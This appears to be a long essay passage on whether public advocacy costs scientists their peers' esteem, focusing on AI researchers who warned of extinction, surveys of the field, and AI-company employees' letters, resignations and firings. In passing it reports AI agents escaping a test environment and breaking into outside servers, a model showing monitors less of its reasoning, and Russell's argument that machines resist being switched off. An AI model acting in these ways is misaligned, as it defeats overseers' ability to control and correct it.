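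Scientists who sign open letters are harder to study. Their signatures are public, but signing takes little time, and hundreds of others may share the blame. The Great Barrington Declaration's signatories are commonly seen as a fringe, which suggests that signing can affect how others judge a scientist, at least on a divisive question. But one dispute isn't enough to establish how large the effect usually is or how long it lasts.

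Scientists' participation in advocacy is some evidence of how risky they think it is for their careers. *Actions speak louder than words*, an article in favor of scientific activism, cites a large survey in which 29 percent of scientists had engaged in climate advocacy, 23 percent had joined legal protests and 10 percent had taken part in civil disobedience. It also cites a survey of authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, in which a quarter had attended demonstrations. Such panels choose authors largely for their standing as researchers, so attending a demonstration is at least compatible with high standing in climate science. However, some may have started demonstrating only after they were eminent enough to do so safely.

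Both *Actions speak louder than words* and van Sebille and colleagues discuss what keeps other scientists from protesting. Some fear reprimands from their institutions or peers. But in a survey of almost 2,000 British academics, a majority cited lack of time, much as scientists did when the Royal Society asked about public engagement. Another important barrier was not knowing anyone who already took part in protests. A climate scientist whose colleagues march has less to fear from colleagues than the only activist in a chemistry department, even if both say the same things in public.

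## What happened to leading AI scientists who warned of extinction

Most experiments on advocacy have used an invented scientist, but the field of artificial intelligence has real examples. Since 2023, some of its most eminent researchers have said publicly that AI could kill everyone. They usually argue that companies may soon build systems more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, that nobody knows how to reliably give such systems the goals their makers intend, and that a system with the wrong goals could stop people from correcting it.

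Warning that AI could cause human extinction seems likely to damage a scientist's standing among peers, because the claim is alarming, nobody can verify it in advance, and it implies that the scientist's colleagues are doing something dangerous. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have all made it repeatedly. All three were already eminent when they did, which fits Daniel Kahneman's advice that discovery should come before fame, so they are a poor guide to what would happen to a less established scientist.

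### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and several hundred others, some from outside the field, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

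The organizers wrote in a short preamble that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared them. The statement was therefore partly a remedy for the fear of losing standing. Researchers who keep quiet because they expect their colleagues to disapprove can see from a long list of respected names that some of those colleagues share their concerns.

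The May statement's brevity made it easier to sign. Two months earlier, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Bengio and Russell signed that letter, but Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not. The May statement proposed no law and gave no odds, so a person who thought the chance of extinction was 1 percent could sign alongside one who thought it was 50. In the experiments with the fictional Dr. Wilson, general calls for action did not measurably hurt his standing, and only advocating a few controversial policies did. The May signatories were making the kind of appeal that seems to do the least harm to a scientist's standing, at least with the public.

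### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who spent decades on artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. He, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for that work. SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026) reports that he joined Google in 2013, when it bought his start-up, and resigned as a vice president in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

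Geoffrey Hinton was 75 and had already won his field's top prize, so he had little to lose. Even so, he thought he couldn't say everything while he worked for a company. The constraint came from loyalty to his employer, and he has not described it as fear of what other scientists would think.

Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, seventeen months after he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The prize was for work on neural networks that dates from the 1980s. The members of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences choose the physics laureates by majority vote, on the advice of a committee. As in the National Academy of Sciences' vote on Sagan, members from distant fields could therefore vote on someone they knew mainly from the news. Hinton's warnings did not prevent the award, and he repeated the warning about extinction in his speech at the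 Nobel banquet. But a majority is easier to win than the two-thirds Sagan needed, and few discoveries of the 1980s had changed so much by 2024, so his prize is weak evidence that a scientist with a lesser achievement would have kept their standing after the same publicity.

Critics can fault Hinton for saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Hospitals still need radiologists, and Hinton has since acknowledged that he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing. His mistake resembles Sagan's forecast about the Kuwaiti oil fires, except that Hinton made it before he started to campaign. It's fair to discount his next forecast with a date attached because of it, but not to think less of his research.

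Hinton's forecasts have become more urgent. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Sagan's account of the nuclear winter threshold would have benefited from a similar caveat. On September 16 Hinton briefed members of the US Congress and afterwards told reporters that lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

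Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had invited both parties to the briefing. Nearly all who came were Democrats, and SBS names John Kennedy of Louisiana as the only Republican. The imbalance matters for Hinton's credibility with the public because Alabrese and colleagues found that Republican respondents gave lower ratings to scientists who sounded like Democrats. Kennedy, however, said that even a 1 percent chance of such a disaster would be reason enough to take it seriously. The attendance shows little about Hinton's standing with other AI researchers, who had no part in it.

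### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio had more to lose than Hinton because he was 59 in 2023 and still leading Mila, a large research institute in Montreal. He has since shifted much of his own research to AI safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on it. Changing subjects late in a career can invite the suspicion Sagan faced, that he moved on before building a body of work, but Bengio had already built one.

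In an August 2023 essay on his website, Bengio attributed some of the resistance he met to how hard it is for AI researchers to accept that their life's work might be dangerous. Like the popularizers' belief that their critics are jealous, this explanation is hard to check. A critic could answer in kind that it's flattering to believe one's own inventions are powerful enough to end the world. But Bengio was also explaining his own earlier reluctance, so his explanation isn't merely an excuse for not answering his colleagues' arguments.

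The British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts write and some 30 countries support. It first appeared in full in January 2025. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that deploying dangerous models that might escape human control was unacceptable. These platforms came from governments, so they are better evidence of his credibility with officials than of his standing among peers. The experts' participation is better evidence of his peer standing, because they agreed to put their names to the report knowing his alarming opinions.

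International Business Times Australia calls him the most-cited living computer scientist by some tallies. As with the TED speakers, most of those citations are to earlier papers, so the total can't show whether colleagues' opinion of him has changed. Researchers who find his warnings absurd still have to cite his work on neural networks if they build on it.

Prizes offer a slightly better comparison, because LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects their warnings about extinction. All three were among the winners of the VinFuture Prize in 2024 and the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering in 2025. If the juries had held the warnings against Hinton and Bengio, they could have honored LeCun and left the other two out. But LeCun has argued his side as publicly as they have argued theirs, so comparing them doesn't show how a silent scientist with the same record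 would have done.

### Stuart Russell

Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, first published in 1995. He warned much earlier than the other two. In 2014 he wrote a newspaper article on the subject with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. He founded a research center on the problem at Berkeley in 2016 and published a popular book, *Human Compatible*, in 2019.

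He argues that engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, and that a capable machine then has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behavior as evidence of it.

A simplified version of a model by Russell and his colleagues shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its owner would gain 10 from a plan and a 40 percent chance that she would lose 20. If the robot goes ahead, the expected result is a loss of 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and she knows which case she is in, she will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, for an expected gain of 6 (0.6 × 10). A robot that wants what its owner wants will therefore let her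 switch it off. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by letting her decide.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticized Russell's book in the *New York Times* in 2019. She thought it implausible that a generally intelligent machine would have so little common sense that it followed an instruction to a result nobody wanted. Russell's side can reply that a machine might understand what people meant but not be built to care. Mitchell and Russell can have this argument without questioning each other's competence, and it doesn't depend on how well known either of them is.

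The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's oldest scholarly bodies, gave Russell its award for research excellence in 2022. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave him an award for AI that benefits humanity. Unlike the Nobel Prize and Bengio's government appointment, these honors came from AI researchers, whose disapproval would matter most. The 2022 award is the best evidence from these three careers that a scientist can warn of extinction without losing his peers' esteem, because it came eight years after Russell began to warn and a year before the subject became respectable.

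Russell was unusual in that his technical papers address the same dangers as his public warnings, so colleagues who doubted him could examine the mathematics. Sagan could offer similar technical work on the climate effects of nuclear war, but not on the size of nuclear arsenals.

### What the critics object to

A colleague can think Hinton is completely wrong about extinction and still want him at her university. Disagreement becomes a loss of standing only when critics start to doubt a scientist's competence or honesty, or deny him what they would give someone else with the same record. Critics often make four charges against the scientists who warned of extinction, and these differ in whether they go beyond disagreement.

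Many critics say the warners are mistaken about the science. LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the fear "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. That month he and Mitchell debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto. He argues that systems trained mostly on text don't understand the physical world and can't plan well, that engineers will decide what drives a machine has, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. His language is contemptuous, but he was describing an idea, and I think most of what he has said about his fellow laureates is also about their ideas.

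Part of LeCun's case has weakened since then. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development done by AI with only light supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Although Anthropic was estimating its own work, the figure is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that these systems can't plan. His other point, that capable machines need not want power, doesn't depend on how capable they are. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about current AI's abilities, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and wants strict regulation, but he thinks literal extinction unlikely.

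Other critics say that the scientists warning of extinction go beyond their evidence. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who says that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that AI could easily make a virus to wipe out humanity. He compares assembling one to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model.

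Xing knows more about viruses than Hinton, who lists "very nasty" viruses among the ways AI might kill people. But Xing concludes that such a virus would more likely fail than work, which is consistent with a 10 percent chance of extinction. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a much smarter system might trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the number, which Hinton admits there is no method for estimating. It is weaker against the reasoning because people can test parts of it, such as whether AI systems evade the controls placed on them.

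This charge resembles the complaint of the climate scientists who dislike colleagues speaking outside their expertise. It can harm a scientist's reputation, but it doesn't have to. Hinton is an expert on how neural networks learn, which is relevant to whether people can control them, but not on epidemics. A colleague could sensibly trust him on the first subject and not the second.

The most serious charge is that the warnings serve company interests, because it casts doubt on the warners' honesty. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to win regulation that would burden their smaller competitors. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for the same purpose. A company also gains if people believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous.

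The charge fits chief executives much better than it fits the three scientists. Hinton pointed out to Ng that he had left Google in order to speak. LeCun's complaint about Hinton and Bengio was milder than his complaint about the executives. He said they were giving ammunition to the lobbyists, which a sincere person can do by accident. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was then giving away its models and stood to lose from rules against that. Russell and Bengio also have interests, since each leads an organization that attracts money when donors worry about AI, but the same is true of anyone who studies a danger.

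The last charge is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made this charge with two colleagues in their reply to the letter of March 2023. They cited the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. This is a disagreement about priorities, and someone can hold this view and still believe that Hinton is an excellent scientist who is sincerely worried. It becomes a judgment of character when critics add that the warners prefer imaginary victims to real ones because concern for real ones would require them to blame their friends.

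Some disagreement carries no such judgment. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay from November, the economics writer Smith (2026) doubts that debates about AI safety should center on how quickly AI might improve itself. It would be odd to call this a Sagan effect, since researchers who dispute a forecast are treating it as worth disputing.

### Whether the warning is a minority view

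A penalty for holding an opinion should shrink as more colleagues come to share it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a study of estimates from 241 AI models, describes a shift in which the possibility of extinction moved from the margins to mainstream debate. The evidence from surveys of AI researchers is more complicated, because their answers depend heavily on the question asked.

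The longest survey series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts conducted the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the results.

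| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Study of AI researchers cited by Portfolio | More than 4,000 | Main concern about AI, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
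| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | Whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat |

The 2023 figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and the figures for Cybernews, a news site, come from Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

The median doubled between the two AI Impacts rounds, but opinion probably moved much less, since the mean rose by only about two points. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. For example, if 52 of 100 researchers say 5 percent and 48 say 10 percent, the median is 5 percent, but it becomes 10 percent if three of the 52 switch to 10.

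In the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome in which people go extinct or permanently lose power. Hinton's figure is therefore near the middle of his field's opinion, although the survey question covered more than extinction and set no ten-year deadline. In the first round, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, so the typical researcher's opinion may not have been far from Russell's even when he began. If so, many researchers privately took the subject seriously when it was disreputable to talk about.

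Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. If only 20 percent of those who didn't reply would have given a chance of at least 10 percent, the share among everyone invited would be about 23 percent, a minority, but too large to be a fringe. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that people have underestimated how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to.

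The 3 percent who named existential risk as their main concern don't contradict the 51 percent, because someone can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry more about what AI is doing to her students. In the 2024 round, 83 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, while 46 percent were that concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

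At those rates, a committee of five AI researchers chosen at random has a 97 percent chance of including at least one who thinks the danger is 10 percent or more (1 − 0.49^5), but only a 14 percent chance of including one who considers it the most important problem with AI (1 − 0.97^5). A candidate who signed the 2023 statement will therefore almost always find someone on the committee who thinks signing was reasonable, while one who has given up most of her other work to campaign about extinction may find nobody who would have done the same.

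Researchers also agreed less about what to do than about the danger. Asked in the 2024 AI Impacts survey which speed of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent of respondents chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Hinton told reporters after his briefing in September 2026, "We need to slow down," but in the 2024 survey that advice had less support than his view of the danger. Support for slowing may have grown since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced work, and Playtech reports that nearly 40 percent of the 103 respondents to the Cybernews survey favored slowing. But these surveys used different samples from the AI Impacts survey, and the Cybernews sample is small.

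Scientists who warn of extinction could be denied an honor that requires a two-thirds vote even after most of their colleagues agree with them. Under that rule, which kept Sagan out of the academy, slightly more than a third of the voters could defeat a candidate. About a third of the AI researchers surveyed wanted faster development, though most of them would presumably not vote against Hinton or Bengio for disagreeing.

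Concern about catastrophe short of extinction is even more widespread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 AI experts in late 2025, after three rounds in which they could revise their answers. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. However, a loss of more than 100 billion dollars counted as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

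Scientists who warn of extinction may also overestimate how much their colleagues agree with them, because their audiences are not typical. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the typical audience member put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 40 to 60 percent before the speakers began, roughly ten times the median among researchers in 2023. A scientist who speaks mostly to people who chose to hear about extinction could conclude that only a few stubborn colleagues still doubt the risk.

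### The paper of September 2026

On September 28, 2026, 22 people published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates rapidly as AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. The group thinks this could compress years of progress into months. Stan reports that they describe humanity's marginalization or extinction as the extreme result if people lose control. They don't predict that outcome. Olson (2026) notes in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they call an intelligence explosion far from certain, since shortages of computing power or diminishing returns to research could prevent it.

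Hinton and Bengio's coauthors on the paper include Andrew Barto, another Turing Award winner; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. More than half of the 22 authors list a university post. In 2023 company leaders had signed a one-sentence statement. Now senior scientists at the companies were writing at length with two of the best-known scientists warning of extinction, which they would hardly have done if those two had become an embarrassment.

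But people who write a paper together choose one another, so the paper can't show how the rest of the field regards them. HotNews' *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă* notes that LeCun took no part. The writers also signed in a personal capacity, which is common for people who work at companies and shows only that their employers had not endorsed the paper.

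The paper also revives the question of company interests. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by a research organization where Chan works, the group wants governments to place auditors inside leading AI companies and to consider a limit on how fast capabilities may grow. Pachocki and Clark were asking for rules that would bind their own employers, which is some evidence of sincerity, though such a limit could also favor companies that are already ahead. Company interest is a less plausible explanation for Barto's involvement, since he is retired from the University of Massachusetts.

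The paper also appeared in a month that was unusually favorable to people warning about AI. Earlier that September, a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that anxiety about AI had reached new highs. Sagan's reputation suffered when his forecast about Kuwait, which people could check, turned out wrong. By contrast, events since 2023 have so far mostly made Hinton's and Bengio's warnings look less eccentric. If progress in AI stalled for ten years, colleagues might judge the same statements more harshly.

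### How to measure a penalty

Three careers can show that scientists who warn of extinction can still win prizes and hold high office, but they can't show how much a warning harms a career on average. The list of signatories to the 2023 statement would allow a better estimate. An investigator could match each academic signatory with non-signatories who had the same specialty, career length and annual h-index in May 2023, then compare the two groups' grants, promotions, invited lectures and elections over the following years.

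Researchers on AI safety cite one another, and their specialty has grown quickly, so signatories could gain citations even while most of the field was turning away from them. The investigator should therefore count only citations from people who neither signed nor work on safety, and compare each person's rate before and after May 2023. Donors who worry about extinction also fund research on it, so she would have to check whether a new grant from them was hiding the loss of an older one.

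Even several hundred signatories might be too few to detect a career penalty. If 30 percent of researchers who did not sign won some grant or promotion, and a heavy penalty cut this to 20 percent for signatories, a study would need about 290 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Many signatories were executives, students or scholars in other subjects, and would not be useful for the comparison.

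AI scientists who warned of extinction have probably faced little penalty in publications, because the largest AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. A reviewer who despises the 2023 statement usually can't tell that a signatory wrote the paper he is reviewing, unless he has seen it online. AI researchers may therefore have fewer ways to punish a colleague than the specialists who judged Roger Smith's grant proposals, and any penalty is more likely to show up in hiring, funding and honors.

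Extending the experiment with otherwise identical applications to four versions of one invented professor would better separate disagreement from loss of standing. In one version she does only research, in a second she explains AI on television, in a third she has signed the extinction statement, and in a fourth she campaigns against biased AI in hiring. The readers would rate her competence and honesty, say whether they would hire her, and give their own estimate of the risk of extinction.

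If readers marked her down equally for both campaigns, they would be objecting to advocacy. If they marked her down only for the extinction statement, and only when they thought the risk negligible, their disagreement would be affecting their judgment of her ability. If even readers who shared her fear thought less of her, the stigma would have persisted without the disagreement that caused it. AI Impacts' list of nearly 20,000 researchers would be a suitable source of readers, since a 10 percent reply rate would give about 500 for each version. Half of them should read that she is a postdoctoral researcher seeking her first permanent job, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell were long past that stage when they spoke out.

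## What junior AI researchers and company employees risk by speaking

The academy members who voted against Sagan could deny him an honor, but he remained a tenured professor at Cornell with a salary and a laboratory. A young researcher at an AI company is more exposed. If her managers object to what she says in public, she can lose her job and her shares in the company. She may also lose the means to do her research, since only a few companies have enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Foreign employees on the usual US work visas who lose their jobs have about 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Few of Hinton's younger colleagues could resign without needing another job, as he did when he left Google at 75.

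An employer can retaliate against an employee for what she said, by firing her or withholding her pay, without anyone thinking less of her. Her colleagues may even admire her for speaking. Her firing is therefore evidence of the Sagan effect only if her managers fired her because they had come to think less of her as a scientist. A law can forbid retaliation, but it can't make anyone respect a colleague.

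### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left that spring and refused to sign. He told the *New York Times* that he had stood to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He ultimately kept it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. Within days, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from their promises, except where the promise was mutual. Two months later, Anthropic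 acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

OpenAI's threat could work even if the company never carried it out. Some former employees may not have noticed the clause or cared about it, but those it did silence could not say so, so the absence of complaints before May 2024 was poor evidence that employees had none. Sagan's critics never had anything this effective, because an academy can't bar a scientist by contract from appearing on television.

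### From 13 signatures to more than a thousand

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising such concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public disclosure where no such process existed.

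Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously. With so few people the pattern could be chance, but it is what one would expect if they feared their employer more than their colleagues' opinion, since colleagues can think badly of former employees as easily as current ones.

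Two years later anonymity had become much less common, at least for one kind of letter.

| Letter | Signatories | Anonymous | Position of the signatories' employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | 6 (46%) | The letter asked them to change their own rules |
| Military AI letter, early 2026 | More than 450 | About half | They were reportedly negotiating a deal of the kind it opposed |
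| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 at launch | 267 (24%) | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The figures for the second letter come from Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. The US Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to abandon limits on military uses of its models. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly discussing the arrangement Anthropic had refused. The signers were therefore opposing something their own managers might want, and about half of them hid their names.

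The statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building advanced AI (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A copy of the launch list shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from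 OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

Signatories are safer in large numbers, partly because each is less likely to be singled out. Suppose a company is willing to lose three employees to make an example of them. Each signatory has a 75 percent chance of being one of the three if four people have signed, but less than a 1 percent chance if 330 have. Employees also have some power when they act together, because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the companies are afraid their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

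A long list of names also lets each employee see what the others think. The organizers of the military letter wrote that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A Google engineer who signed the July statement similarly said that coordination becomes possible once people at every company see that the rest also want to slow down. The one-sentence statement of 2023 had also helped researchers in this way when they assumed their colleagues would disapprove.

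### What an endorsed letter can't show

The July signatories had a third kind of protection, because their bosses signed too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division are near the top of the list. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which accepts that the world may one day need to pace AI development. A junior engineer takes little risk by publicly agreeing with the head of her company. She might even worry that managers would notice if she didn't sign.

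For the same reason, the letter is weak evidence on whether dissent is safe. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, and no company had to change its plans, though CNN's headline called the letter a demand for a slowdown. Testing whether employees can safely disagree requires a case in which they say something the company doesn't want to hear.

Some of the 70 public comments on the list come closer to this. A Google employee wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. An operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's aim of building machines smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal". Both went well beyond the text their companies had endorsed. But the comments were part of a campaign that executives supported, so it would be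 harder to punish an employee for one of them than for saying the same thing in a newspaper.

Almost a quarter of the signatories still preferred to be anonymous. Some may have feared managers below the chief executive, or future employers. Others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

### Resigning first

Employees who went further than the letter mostly resigned before or as they spoke. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a letter saying that the world was "in peril". Landymore complained in *Doom and Gloom* that Sharma's letter gave almost no specifics. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation in July over the company's contract with the Pentagon. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he had first gathered more than 250 colleagues' support for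 a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal. Google did not adopt the proposal, but he seems to have left by choice, which is some evidence that an employee there could organize opposition without losing his job.

Jacob Coxon's resignation drew by far the most attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported more than 115 million views a day later.

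Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested. He had been there four months, and the first shares vest after six. Giving them up is good evidence of his sincerity, since he could easily have waited two more months. But he would have lost the same shares if he had left for any other reason. Kokotajlo had faced a penalty for refusing to be silent, which deters criticism much more directly than a penalty for leaving early.

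NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that Coxon still held OpenAI stock, so he could lose money if people believed what he said about OpenAI. He was also careful about what he accused Anthropic of. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what the pressure to win would do later.

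Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was the first prominent former colleague to react to Coxon. He replied in public that Coxon was correct about what people there believed, and that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Hubinger said this as a current employee, so an extinction warning evidently doesn't end a career at Anthropic. Such a warning is close to the company's own position, since its investor prospectus lists an existential threat among the risks of AI.

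Coxon and Hubinger disagreed about whether Anthropic was behaving responsibly. At a company whose leaders already talk about extinction, an employee who puts the risk at 10 percent is not unusual, but one who concludes that the company should stop training its next model is challenging its business. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, they expect an alarming statement to hurt their credibility with the public more than their standing among their peers.

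People who left OpenAI as critics have often found work. Jan Leike, who said when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", went to Anthropic. The July 2026 list also shows a William Saunders and a Daniel M. Ziegler at Anthropic, almost certainly the two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter by name. All three were experienced in a specialty that a rival wanted. An unknown engineer who criticized her employer and couldn't find another job would be much less likely to appear in the news, so these cases can't show how often critics find new work.

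### The firings at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all signed the July statement by name. The company had been looking for the source of a leak about the design of its newest model, Astra, which reportedly showed human monitors less of its reasoning than earlier models did. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated in the *Hindustan Times*, gives the fullest account. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

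The researchers deny leaking anything, and so does Greenblatt. Korbak had been on the team that worked with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt's help. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had urged companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from what he shared. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang says managers told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and she reported the incident herself.

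OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it found a "pattern of misconduct", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It has published no details. Wang's case is also puzzling because, according to the Journal's report, a spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the email access itself.

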